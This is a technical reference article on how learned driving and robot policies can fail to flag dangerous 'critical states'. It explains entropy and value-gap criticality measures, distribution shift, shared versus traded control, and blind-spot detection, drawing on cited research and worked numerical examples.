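# When a learned policy misses a dangerous state and a person must step in

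## Learned policies and the people who supervise them

A learned policy is a rule, acquired through training, that determines a machine's next action from what the machine observes. Learned policies steer cars, fly small drones and move robot arms, often supervised by a person who can take over. This arrangement depends on the person noticing when the policy is about to go wrong, but the policy's output sometimes contains no sign of it.

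A self-driving car that has learned to stop for pedestrians at crosswalks might not slow down when a woman steps out between two parked cars with no crosswalk in sight. The passenger can see that the next second matters a great deal, but the policy computes much the same numbers as it would on an empty street.

The scene builds on an illustration from *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* by Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018). They imagine a car whose policy marks three situations where stopping is critical: a red light, a person on a crosswalk, and an empty crosswalk. One prospective passenger sees these and declines to ride because the third is plainly a mistake. Another is willing to ride but knows she may have to take control if someone crosses outside a crosswalk, because the policy did not mark that situation.

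A critical state here is one where the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome. The situation with the woman between the parked cars is an *unflagged* critical state, meaning that a competent person considers it critical but the policy's numbers don't indicate that it is. Huang and colleagues argue that a person who meets such a state should take control immediately. To judge that advice, one needs to know what the numbers are, where they come from, and what "taking control" involves.

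### What a policy computes

Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting one step at a time. The *state* is the description of the situation that the policy receives. The *action* is what the machine does. The *reward* is a number that scores the result using rules the designers write. In a highway simulator that Huang and colleagues used, the state held the car's lane, position and heading, and the relative positions, headings and speeds of nearby cars. The action was a single number between −1 and 1 that changed the steering angle. The reward rose with forward progress and fell when the car got close to others, drifted off the centre of its lane or steered sharply.

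When the machine takes action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and the machine receives the reward R(s, a, s′). A *policy* π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action available in state s. A discount factor γ, above 0 and at most 1, lets designers give later rewards less weight than immediate ones.

The *action value*, or Q-value, is the total future reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state:

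Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the value of the best action a′ available in the next state, which in turn includes the value of the state after that, and so on. This is the form in the 2018 paper, and it assumes good choices from the next step onward. Many other authors average over the actions the policy would actually take, which gives a lower value when the policy is about to make a mistake.

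In an invented example, with a pedestrian in front of the car, braking might be worth 8 (a small delay) and holding speed −90 (probably a collision). On an empty road, braking might be worth 9.9 and holding speed 10. The first state is critical and the second is not because the gap between the two actions is much larger in the first. But the car has only estimates of these values from training, and for the woman between the parked cars those estimates could easily be 9.9 and 10.

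### Two ways to train a policy

In *reinforcement learning* the machine learns by trial and error, often in simulation. It starts with poor estimates of each action's value, tries actions, and records the reward and the state that follows. After each batch of experience, the training program moves the estimate Q(s, a) toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, then shifts the policy toward actions with higher estimates. A collision therefore lowers the value of the action just before it, and later updates lower the values of the actions that led there. Many current methods use one neural network for the policy and another for the action values, and update them in turn. Training gives both networks little basis for handling situations that never came up.

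*Imitation learning* uses demonstrations instead of a reward. People demonstrate the task, the training program collects pairs of situations and actions, and the policy learns to predict what the demonstrator would have done. A car trained this way stops at crosswalks because the human drivers in its data did. The basic method produces probabilities over actions but no action values, so any information about how the policy assesses a situation has to come from the probabilities. These partly reflect how much the demonstrators varied, which is different from how much was at stake. Developers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) notes that most recent robot control work based on reinforcement learning uses imitation with later fine-tuning by trial and error.

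### Entropy, and training a policy to be random

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. For a single state it is

H = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all actions. Suppose there are only two, brake and hold speed. A policy that picks each half the time has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), the maximum for two actions. At 90% against 10% the entropy falls to 0.33, at 99% against 1% to 0.06, and a policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of zero.

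Ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee that low entropy marks the states where the choice of action matters. If holding speed is worth 10 and braking 9.9, the policy that collects the most reward always holds speed, so its entropy is zero, just as it would be if the alternative were a collision. Huang and colleagues point out that the result can be an essentially deterministic policy, for which every state looks critical.

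*Maximum-entropy* training deals with this by rewarding the policy for acting randomly. At every step, the objective adds a bonus of α · H to the reward, where H is the policy's entropy and α, the temperature, sets the weight of the bonus. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe the aim as succeeding at the task "while acting as randomly as possible". The critical-states paper used their method, soft actor-critic (SAC).

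A case with two actions shows why this makes the policy random where a worse choice loses little reward. Let the temperature α be 1, and let the better action's value exceed the other's by D. Compared with always taking the better action, choosing by coin toss loses D/2 of expected reward and gains a bonus of 0.69. The loss is only 0.05 when the gap is 0.1, but it is 49 when the gap is 98, far more than the bonus. The optimal policy lies between these two extremes and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). For the invented values above, the formula gives the following.

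| Situation | Value of braking | Value of holding speed | Chance of braking | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty road | 9.9 | 10 | 48% | 0.69 |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | 8 | −90 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |
| Pedestrian, no crosswalk (policy's estimate) | 9.9 | 10 | 48% | 0.69 |
| Pedestrian, no crosswalk (true values) | 8 | −90 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |

The third row is the problem case because the entropy accurately reflects the policy's estimates, but those estimates are wrong. The person in the passenger seat has estimates roughly like those in the fourth row.

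Entropy also has no absolute scale. It depends on the temperature α relative to the size of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten without changing α makes the same policy look far more certain. Haarnoja and colleagues found that a badly chosen temperature can drastically degrade performance, and they added a procedure that adjusts it automatically.

SAC's bonus for randomness can also lead it to choose a worse plan. Zhang and colleagues showed this with a small example that has two branches. On the good branch, actions in the middle tenth of the range earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. On the bad branch, every action earns −1. The best plan is to take the good branch and then act precisely. SAC learned to take the bad branch because it could act randomly there and collect the bonus without reducing its reward. PPO, a widely used method without the maximum-entropy objective,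 learned to take the good branch.

The same thing happened with a simulated vehicle about to leave its path at speed. The SAC policy steered further off, while the PPO policy braked and steered back. SAC did worse than PPO in three tasks with complex dynamics but clearly better in three others, so these results don't show that SAC is worse in general. But a training objective that makes entropy informative can also lead a policy away from states where only a narrow set of actions is safe. The action values that SAC learns also include future entropy bonuses, so they are not pure forecasts of reward.

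### Distribution shift

A policy that does well in training may do badly in use if the two differ, a difference called *distribution shift*. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely. Tasks in training and in use share the same possible states, actions and rewards, but they come from different distributions, in which the starting situations and the way the world responds to actions vary. In the paper's setup, the policy has mastered its training tasks and first needs help on tasks unlike any it has practised.

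Suppose nearly every pedestrian in training appeared on a crosswalk. A policy that brakes for people and one that brakes for painted stripes would then earn almost the same reward. They would behave differently on a street with a person and no stripes, or at a crosswalk with nobody on it. This is why the imagined car's habit of treating empty crosswalks as critical is a useful clue about which policy it learned.

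Danesh and colleagues add that the helper also causes shift, since no helper was present in training. If the passenger swerves around the woman and then hands back control, the car may be at an angle across the lane, a position its own driving would never have produced.

### Blended control and traded control

*Shared autonomy* is the general name for arrangements in which a person and an automated system both help control one machine. Its two forms are shared control and traded control. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces the distinction to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank, where a person and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and *trade* control when they work on it at different times.

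Blended control is the first form. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common recipe, a weighted sum:

final command = (1 − w) · human command + w · machine command

The weight w runs from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the machine does), and it can change from moment to moment, for instance with the system's confidence about what the person wants. The approach is common in assistive robotics, where the person's signal may be weak or noisy. It is also spreading to newer systems. *SAPS* (2026), for example, mixes a person's remote-control commands with the output of a pretrained model that turns images and language into robot motion.

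*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) notes that blending the person's action with the policy's may produce an action worse than either. If the passenger brakes fully for the woman in the road while the policy holds speed, an equal weighting makes the car brake at half strength, so it needs about twice the distance to stop.

In traded control, only one party acts at a time. Danesh and colleagues represent this with a variable that is set to "novice" or "expert" at each step, and that party's policy alone chooses the action. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists say "shared control" when they mean a person monitoring a machine that does the work, which is traded control. They also disagree about which form suits cars. One of them thinks shared control, in which the driver and the machine steer together through forces on the wheel, keeps drivers engaged, while another thinks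 traded control is better for road safety. They agree that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones.

This reference is about traded control, and about one direction of it, from the machine to the person. (Automatic emergency braking trades control the other way.)

### Who starts the handover, and when

The machine initiates a *requested takeover*. SAE, which publishes the standard levels of driving automation, defines a "request to intervene" in its summary of *automated driving* as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. Researchers have proposed many rules for when a system should send one, and most require some internal sign of trouble.

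In an *unprompted takeover*, the person takes control without being warned to. Rules for driver assistance already rely on drivers to do this. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. It requires the driver to monitor the road and the system permanently, and states that the system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions. The driver may override the system at any time with the brake, accelerator, transmission or steering.

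*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models the difference between handovers that the machine requests and overrides that the person attempts unprompted. If the machine requests a handover and the person accepts, control is certain to pass. An unprompted override happens only with probability p, which represents the person's attention, trust and workload. Let G be the reduction in the team's future cost if the person takes over, and h the cost of switching. An unprompted attempt is worth making when p · G > h, or equivalently G > h/p. The reduction must therefore exceed about 1.1 times the switching cost for an alert supervisor with p = 0.9, and five times the switching cost for a tired or trusting one with p = 0.2.

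The value of p for real operators is unknown, and Banik and Hovakimyan leave measuring it to later work. Their model also assumes that both parties minimise the same cost function, so it cannot represent a state that only the person recognises as dangerous.

A person can also step in before the policy is in use, rather than taking over from it later, by looking at how it behaves and declining to deploy it, as the first passenger does in the crosswalk illustration. She then has time to think, but she sees only a sample of situations, and a list of critical states based on the policy's numbers will leave out any that the policy did not flag.

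The supervisor can also approve single actions. UNECE provides for "driver-confirmed" manoeuvres, and some software agents likewise wait for permission before they run a command. The supervisor sees the actual situation while the machine waits, but this only helps with actions that trigger a request, and holding speed on an ordinary street would not trigger one.

The remaining option is for a person to take over during operation. The passenger has to notice the woman, realise that the car is not going to brake, and reach the pedal. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 14 metres for every second this takes.

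## Critical states as the policy and the person see them

Whether a policy flags the woman between the parked cars depends on a formula and a threshold. Huang and colleagues give two formulas, one using the policy's probabilities over actions and the other using its action values.

### Two definitions

Under the first definition, a state s is critical for a policy π if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold t:

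H(π(· | s)) < t

Under this definition, a state is critical when the policy strongly prefers a few actions, which is treated as a sign that the choice matters. The definition works for any policy that outputs probabilities.

The second definition compares the best action with the average one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The maximum and the average are both over all actions available in s. The left-hand side, the *gap*, is the expected loss of reward if the machine chooses its next action at random instead of taking the best one. Averaging requires a finite list of actions, so Huang and colleagues divided the steering range in their highway simulator into 200 evenly spaced actions.

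Neither formula specifies a value for t. In their driving experiment, Huang and colleagues ranked 10,000 recorded time steps and kept the most critical tenth. This kind of ranking always flags some time steps, even if the policy's action values are nearly equal in every state.

Their training method, SAC, produces both probabilities and action values, so they could try both definitions. They found the value-based one more reliable because a policy can learn to exploit features of its environment to raise its entropy. They give the example of action clipping. Suppose a simulator reduces any steering command above 1 to 1. A policy that spreads its probability over commands between 1 and 3 receives the bonus for randomness, but the car steers equally hard every time. The entropy-based definition misses this state because the entropy is high even though the behaviour is fixed.

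*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which is about explaining the behaviour of opaque agents, also warns that a search for only low-entropy states can miss critical ones. Its example is a red traffic light, where the agent's entropy can be high.

The value-based definition has its own weakness with SAC, whose action values include entropy bonuses. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network on the same experience without those bonuses. For the simulated vehicle that SAC steered off its path, these plain values identified a small region of good actions. A gap computed from plain values is therefore closer to what the definition is meant to measure.

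### The woman between the parked cars, in numbers

Suppose the threshold t is 10 and the car, already close to the woman, can brake, keep its speed or swerve. The true values might be 0 for braking, −100 for keeping speed and −60 for swerving into the parked cars. Their average is −53.3, so the gap between the best value and the average is 53.3. This is well above t, so the state is critical.

The policy has only its learned values, which might be 9, 10 and 8.6. Their average is 9.2, so the gap between the highest value and the average is 0.8. The policy flags nothing and rates keeping its speed highest.

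Switching to the entropy definition doesn't help. At a temperature of 1, these learned values give a 62% chance of keeping speed, 23% of braking and 15% of swerving. The entropy is 0.92, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three actions. In a policy trained this way, the probabilities follow from the action values, so the two definitions are not independent checks.

Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would flag the woman, but it would also flag every stretch of ordinary road where the policy slightly prefers one speed to another.

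### One disastrous action among two hundred

The gap can also be small when every value is right. Suppose 199 of 200 steering actions are worth 10 and one is worth −1000. The average is 4.95, so the gap is only 5.05 and the state stays below the threshold. This is correct by the paper's definition, since a random choice will almost certainly be fine. But a person reading the list of flagged states would not learn that one of the available actions was ruinous.

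Other researchers have proposed measures that treat this case differently. The table shows the results of five measures for the woman in the road, the case just described, and its mirror image, in which one action is worth 10 and the other 199 are worth −1000.

| Measure | Woman, true values | Woman, learned values | One disastrous action in 200 | One good action in 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
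| Best minus average | 53.3 | 0.8 | 5.05 | 1,004.95 |
| Best minus worst | 100 | 1.4 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Best minus second best | 60 | 1 | 0 | 1,010 |
| Standard deviation | 41.1 | 0.6 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Entropy (temperature 1) | nearly 0 | 0.92 | 5.29 (maximum 5.30) | nearly 0 |

HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks scenes for a summary of an agent's behaviour, uses the best-minus-worst measure. *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline for its own summaries. The measure easily detects states where a single action would be disastrous, but it also flags many states that people would consider routine. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight road with no traffic. Hardly anyone would call that critical, yet a sudden turn of the wheel could put the car into a wall. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022)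 reports something similar from a small version of Pac-Man, where the measure picked out states with Pac-Man right next to food. Eating the food and moving away from it have very different values, but one would not expect Pac-Man to need guidance there.

*The Concept of Criticality* suggests giving more weight to plausible actions, perhaps by looking at what the agent currently does. That would remove the false alarm on the empty road, but it would also make the measure depend more on the policy's behavior, which is unhelpful if that behavior is the problem.

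*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) scores a state by the value of the best action minus the value of the second best. This suits a game like Pac-Man, which has only a few moves. With 200 steering angles, the angle next to the best one is usually almost as good, so the score would be close to zero in nearly every state.

Several papers use the spread of the values instead. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses their variance during training to find states where the agent should mostly take its best-known action rather than experiment. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rates criticality from 0 to 1, and a human teacher can supply the rating, as a driving instructor might. But the spread can be the same in a state where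 almost any action works as in one where almost none does. It is 71.2 in both of the last two columns of the table, which show these two cases.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) give another example in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose there are 21 actions, where the policy's choice earns a reward of 100 and the other 20 each earn −100. The variance of the rewards is about 1,814. If the rewards are spread evenly from −100 to 100, the variance doubles to about 3,667, although abandoning the policy's choice reduces the expected reward by only about half as much.

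So the choice of formula matters a good deal when the values are right, but no measure flags the woman in the column of learned values.

### Mistakes that take more than one step

All of these measures are based on what happens if the next action is bad. In the 2018 paper's formula, the machine then acts as well as possible from the following step onward. This matters for a system that decides many times a second, because the bad action lasts only a fraction of a second.

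Suppose the woman is 40 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. Braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. Keeping its speed for another tenth of a second makes almost no difference, because it can still brake at the next step. The gap in value between braking and continuing therefore stays small for nearly two seconds and becomes large only when the car must brake immediately. Even a policy with perfect values would flag the state at about the moment when a passenger would already need her foot on the brake.

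Grushin and colleagues measure longer mistakes. Their *true criticality* is the expected drop in total reward if random actions replace the policy's choices for n consecutive steps before the policy resumes. To estimate it, they save a game at some point, let the policy play on, and then replay the same stretch many times with random actions inserted. This is far too slow to do live, so they record how true criticality relates to a number that can be computed immediately, such as the difference between the best and worst action values. They use this relationship to calculate a *safety margin*, the number of consecutive random actions the agent can take before the expected loss passes a chosen tolerance, with roughly 95% confidence.

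The tests used two Atari games. In Beamrider, a shooting game, an agent trained with the A3C method had an average safety margin of 9.2 steps at one tolerance setting, but only 2.5 steps just before it lost. One step before 47% of its losses, the easily computed number was in the top 5% of all its readings. The paper concludes that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the agent's losses. For a second agent, trained with the APE-X method, the share was only 22%. Most losses therefore fell outside the top 5% (53% for the A3C agent and 78% for the APE-X agent), and a flag one step before a loss may come too late to help.

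True criticality can be negative when the policy is about to make a mistake, because a random action may be better than the one the policy chooses. In the example of the woman, the policy keeps its speed, which is worth −100, while a random action is worth −53.3 on average, so the criticality for one step is −46.7. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when the agent's own action causes the loss. They argue that the proxy measure, which takes less compute, will usually still be high, because the policy has learned from similar situations where it acted well. This seems reasonable when the agent mishandles a familiar danger, but the argument doesn't apply when the policy has learned nothing relevant about the danger.

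They considered measuring the loss against an optimal policy instead, which would make criticality depend only on the situation. That is closer to what the passenger means when she calls a moment critical. They rejected this approach as impractical because finding an optimal policy can be intractable.

Grushin and colleagues also point out that earlier tests of such measures mostly penalised false alarms and tended to ignore misses. Their own tests found a clear case of misses, which shows that an agent can perform well without giving reliable flags. The agent played Pong, a simple table-tennis game, almost perfectly, averaging over 20 of a possible 21 points, yet its numbers for the importance of some situations appeared too low.

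### Uncertainty, novelty and risk

Criticality is easy to confuse with three other properties of a state. *Uncertainty* is how unreliable the policy's estimates are. *Novelty* is how different the state is from those in training, and *risk* is how likely the policy is to fail from there.

Entropy is the main source of confusion, because researchers interpret it in two incompatible ways. Huang and colleagues take high entropy to mean that the choice of action hardly matters. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, take it as a sign that the state is new to the policy. They reasoned that training lowers a policy's entropy in the situations it covers, so high entropy should indicate an unfamiliar one.

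Each reading makes sense for the training method used, since Huang and colleagues used SAC and Sedlmeier and colleagues used PPO, where any bonus for randomness is usually small. But an entropy of 0.92 for the woman in the road could mean either that the policy has learned that all three actions are fine or that it has learned nothing about women between parked cars.

Entropy also failed to detect unfamiliar states reliably. Sedlmeier and colleagues trained policies on a few levels of a platform game and tested whether entropy could distinguish those levels from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.76 for the eight policies that mastered the game. It scored between 0.71 and 0.78 for snapshots of the same policies taken after their first training update, when they could hardly play.

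A more direct way to estimate novelty is to train several policies on different random samples of the same demonstrations and see whether they agree. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) measures disagreement by the variance of the policies' chosen actions. The policies should choose similar actions in situations the demonstrations cover well, but they tend to diverge in unfamiliar situations because they have no demonstrations to copy.

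Hoque and colleagues point out that a state's novelty doesn't show how precisely a robot must act. Moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth may be familiar to the robot and still leave little room for error. They call such states bottlenecks. Conversely, a robot arm in an unusual position with nothing nearby is in a novel state that isn't critical.

To catch the bottlenecks they estimate risk separately, as

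risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_success(s, a)

where Q_success is the estimated chance of eventually completing the task after action a, with later success counting for less. They trust this estimate only in states similar to the training data. In a new kind of state, the risk estimate could be as wrong as the action values are for the woman in the road.

Criticality can also be high when risk is low, or low when risk is high. A red light is critical, but it carries little risk if the car reliably stops. In the highway simulator that Huang and colleagues used, crashes were often inevitable because the policy could only steer and all the surrounding cars were slower. If every steering angle leads to a crash worth −100, the gap is zero, so the formula does not count the state as critical even though a crash is certain.

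A supervisor with a brake pedal might see that last situation very differently. Whether a state is critical depends on which actions are available, and she may have some that the policy lacks. A state can therefore be critical for her but not for the policy, even if the policy has estimated all its own options correctly.

More recent work on supervising robots also distinguishes criticality from novelty. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists several situations where human attention is most informative. These include the moment before an irreversible contact, which is critical, and a state the policy has not trained on, which is novel.

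### Comparing the two sets

Huang and colleagues write C_π for the set of states the policy flags and C_h for the set the person considers critical. Nobody can compare the two sets directly, because C_h exists only in the person's head and may differ between people. The developers can instead show a person examples from C_π, along with the action the policy takes in each, and let them look for mismatches.

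She might find three kinds:

- *Missed states* are in her set but not in the policy's. The paper's example is a car that does not treat stopping at a red light as critical.
- *Needless flags* are in the policy's set but not in hers, as when a car treats slowing down as critical although there is still plenty of room ahead.
- *Wrong actions* occur in states that both consider critical, but where the policy prefers something she can see is a mistake.

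The person can see a needless flag or a wrong action on the screen, but to find a critical state that the policy missed, she has to think of it herself.

*Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2018 work, defends showing critical states as a concise summary of a policy, since the policy has no strong preference among actions in any other state. That is a good reason to show them to someone who wants to know what the policy has learned to prioritize, but a weaker one if she wants to know where it will fail, because the summary omits dangerous states that the policy does not flag as critical.

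Huang and colleagues call needless flags the least serious of the errors. But they also have a hunch that a policy whose flags make no sense has not understood its task and will fail in situations outside its training, even if it performs well in training. They leave the question open.

### The argument for taking control at once

Suppose the person sees nothing badly wrong in the examples and uses the policy under her supervision. Huang and colleagues argue that every state she then meets falls into one of three cases, and they give separate advice for each.

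| The state is | Her position | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| not critical to her | She does not mind which action the policy takes | Leave the policy in control |
| critical to her and flagged | She has seen and approved what the policy does in such states | Trust the policy |
| critical to her and unflagged | She overlooked the omission when she approved the policy | Take control immediately |

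The display is supposed to help her tell the last two rows apart. Without it, she would be tempted to intervene in every critical state and couldn't tell which ones required it.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Her own judgement of which states are critical is right.
2. Her approval of the policy's actions in the states shown carries over to similar states.
3. She can infer from the examples which kinds of state the policy does not flag.
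4. She recognises an unflagged critical state when it arises, and acts in time.

Even if all four hold, the advice in the last row doesn't strictly follow. The policy has no strong preference in an unflagged state, but a weak preference can still be for the right action. Swapping two of the learned values for the woman in the road, so that braking is worth 10 and keeping speed 9, leaves the gap at 0.8 and the state unflagged. But a car that always takes its highest-rated action would now brake, and the passenger would have taken control unnecessarily.

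*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) uses the term "deviation states" for safety-critical states where the agent's action deviates from the expert's. These are the states where a takeover helps. They include some states that were flagged as critical but where the agent still acts wrongly, and they exclude unflagged critical states where the agent's action matches the expert's.

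The advice works better as a bet than as a deduction. Let q be the chance that the policy acts wrongly, L the reward lost if it does, and c the cost of taking over. Taking control is worthwhile when

q · L > c

In the example of the woman in the road, the loss L from keeping speed is 100. If an unnecessary takeover has a loss of 5, because sudden braking might startle the driver behind, it is better to intervene whenever the chance of a wrong action is above 5%. L is large by definition in a critical state, so even modest doubt about the policy is enough to justify intervening.

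The value of q depends on how the policy chooses actions. If it picks them at random according to its probabilities, as policies trained for maximum entropy do during training, it spreads its choices widely in an unflagged state. With the original learned values, it fails to brake 77% of the time, so the advice is clearly sound in this case. If the policy always takes the highest-rated action, the missing flag shows only that its preference was slight, and q could be anything from 0 to 1.

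The same comparison applies to flagged states. The person has watched the policy act correctly in similar states, so she has reason to think q is small there and should usually leave the policy alone. People don't find this easy. In the paper's Pong study, almost half of the participants who had seen only correct examples still took control in a similar critical state.

The first premise, that her judgement is right, fails when she misses a danger. The state then falls into the first row of the table and she does nothing, even if the policy flagged it correctly, for instance because a radar picked up something that fog hid from her. The argument has no separate place for flagged states that she wrongly considers routine. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* compares two ways of deciding when a person should step in, the operator's own judgement and a learned system that directs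 her attention, and finds that neither has been shown to detect every unsafe state.

The second premise is doubtful when conditions change, because the examples come from recordings of the policy at work, usually in its training environment. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that always starts in the same room during training and takes nearly the same route to its goal. In use it starts in a different room, which no selection of critical states from those recordings will include. A passenger who approves a car's behaviour at sunny crosswalks likewise has little basis for judging it at an icy one, even if the two look alike to her.

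The third premise requires the most from her. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the user must generalise correctly from the examples to find missed states, and they list this burden among the main drawbacks of their approach. In the driving experiment, they grouped similar flagged states and showed ten examples per policy. She can't tell whether a kind of situation is absent from those ten because the policy doesn't flag it, because it never came up in the recordings, or because a more critical example represented its group. Huang and colleagues propose showing her more states, including ones that aren't critical, to correct her picture of the policy.

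She could avoid most of this inference by being more cautious and taking control in any critical state unlike those she has approved. Then she only has to remember what she saw, not work out which states the policy leaves unflagged. She would take over needlessly more often, though, because she would also intervene in states that the policy flags and handles well but that were not among the ten examples.

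The fourth premise is also in tension with how she got into this position. According to the paper, an unflagged critical state during operation is one she forgot about when she approved the policy. The argument therefore relies on her to quickly notice a state she missed when she had time to think.

She could easily miss at approval that the list contains no pedestrians away from crosswalks, yet still recognise the danger on the street. At approval, she has to think of that situation unprompted, out of all the situations a car might meet. On the street, she can see the woman in front of her and only has to recognise that a person in the road is in danger.

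But the fourth premise requires more than recognising the danger. The car has stopped for every pedestrian the driver has seen so far, all of them on crosswalks. If she thinks of the woman as just another pedestrian, as most people would, then this is a kind of critical state she has already approved, and the argument implies that she should trust the policy. To take control in time, she has to realise that the missing crosswalk makes this a different case for the car, even though it makes no difference to her.

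## Why a policy fails to see the danger

Huang and colleagues compute criticality from the policy's own learned values. In the case of the woman between the parked cars, the learned value of keeping speed was 10, but the true value was −100. Several problems in training can cause an error like this.

The description of the scene that the policy receives may leave the woman out. Alternatively, the camera image may show her, but the network discards that part of the image because nothing in training depended on it. Or the network may distinguish her from an empty road but still overvalue keeping speed, because the car never drove towards a person during training. The learned values could be the same in all three cases, but the first requires a richer description, the second a different way of training, and the third more experience.

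### Situations that look identical to the agent

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents whose description of the world lacks something important. In its example, a car learns to drive in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. When an ambulance approaches on a real street, the car confidently keeps driving instead of pulling over, because its description of the scene is the same with and without the ambulance.

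Write φ(s) for the agent's description of a real situation s. Many real situations can share one description z, and the policy π has to choose the same action, π(z), in all of them. The description z is a *blind spot* if

π(z) is unacceptable in at least one real situation s with φ(s) = z

An outside judge, such as a person watching the car, decides what is acceptable.

More simulator training doesn't help. Suppose driving on is normally worth 10 and pulling over 5, but with an ambulance behind the car, driving on is worth −50 and pulling over 8. The simulator contains no ambulances, so further training only makes the estimate of 10 more precise.

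Training on real streets would help less than one might expect, because the policy can learn only one average value per action for all the situations that look alike to it. If an ambulance is present in 1% of them, driving on has an average value of 9.4 and pulling over about 5. The policy therefore drives on, which is the best single choice for these situations but is wrong whenever there is an ambulance. Pulling over becomes the better choice only when ambulances are present in more than about 8% of these situations, and the car would then also pull over in all those without one.

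Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy as it is and train a second model to predict its blind spots, so that the agent can ask for help there. But taken literally, the definition makes almost every stretch of road a blind spot for a car that can't detect ambulances, since one could turn up anywhere. The second model is useful only if blind spots tend to occur with something the agent observes. An ambulance's size or colour might serve, even if the agent has no feature for emergency vehicles.

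### Why safe labels prove so little

The second model learns from labels. A judge looks at a real situation and marks the agent's action as acceptable or unacceptable, but the agent can only attach that label to its own description of the situation, z. One unacceptable label is enough for z to meet the definition, which requires only one bad case. An acceptable label shows only that the action was fine in one of the situations z describes, and another may include an ambulance that makes the same action unacceptable.

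If a fraction f of those situations are dangerous, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all get a safe label is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1%, a hundred labels will all be safe 37% of the time, and three hundred will 5% of the time.

Demonstrations give even weaker information, because if the expert pulls over where the agent would have driven on, the agent's action may have been unacceptable, or both actions may have been fine.

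The method deals with these problems in three steps:

1. *Combining the labels.* A majority vote would fail, since a description with nine safe labels and one unacceptable label is a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for reconciling unreliable labels. It makes a rough guess for each description by averaging its labels. From the guesses it estimates how often a blind spot gets a safe label and how often a safe description gets an unacceptable one. It then revises the guesses using those error rates, and repeats until they settle. Where the judge rates the agent's own action, the program fixes the second error rate at zero.
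2. *Oversampling.* Blind spots are rare, so a model that always predicted "safe" would usually be right. The program repeats the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common, then trains a classifier (a random forest) to predict blind spots from the features the agent has.
3. *Calibration.* Oversampling makes blind spots look more common than they are. The program sets aside 30% of the data beforehand and picks the cutoff at which the share of predicted blind spots there matches their share in the training data.

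### What demonstrations and corrections leave out

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple video games, each with a training version and a changed version that stood in for the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the changed version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is dangerous to stand under, but the agent has no feature for the type of fruit. In FlappyBird, the agent learns to fly a bird high between pipes. In the changed version, flying high near copper pipes is dangerous, but the agent has no feature for the pipe material.

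A policy trained on the changed version of each game acted as the judge, and no people took part. A strict judge accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to more serious mistakes.

The table gives the F1 score in Catcher for unlabeled descriptions. This score combines the share of predicted blind spots that are real with the share of real blind spots that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns show the results in FlappyBird when the agent asked for help at predicted blind spots.

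| Source of the labels | Catcher F1, strict judge | Catcher F1, lenient judge | FlappyBird reward, lenient judge | How often it asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings of the agent's action in random states | 0.99 | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |
| The expert's action in random states | 0.99 | 0.83 | not tested | not tested |
| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.27 | −186 | 23% |
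| Demonstrations, then a review of each mismatch | 0.45 | 0.15 | −373 | 5% |
| None (never asks) | | | −316 | 0% |
| None (always asks) | | | 13 | 100% |

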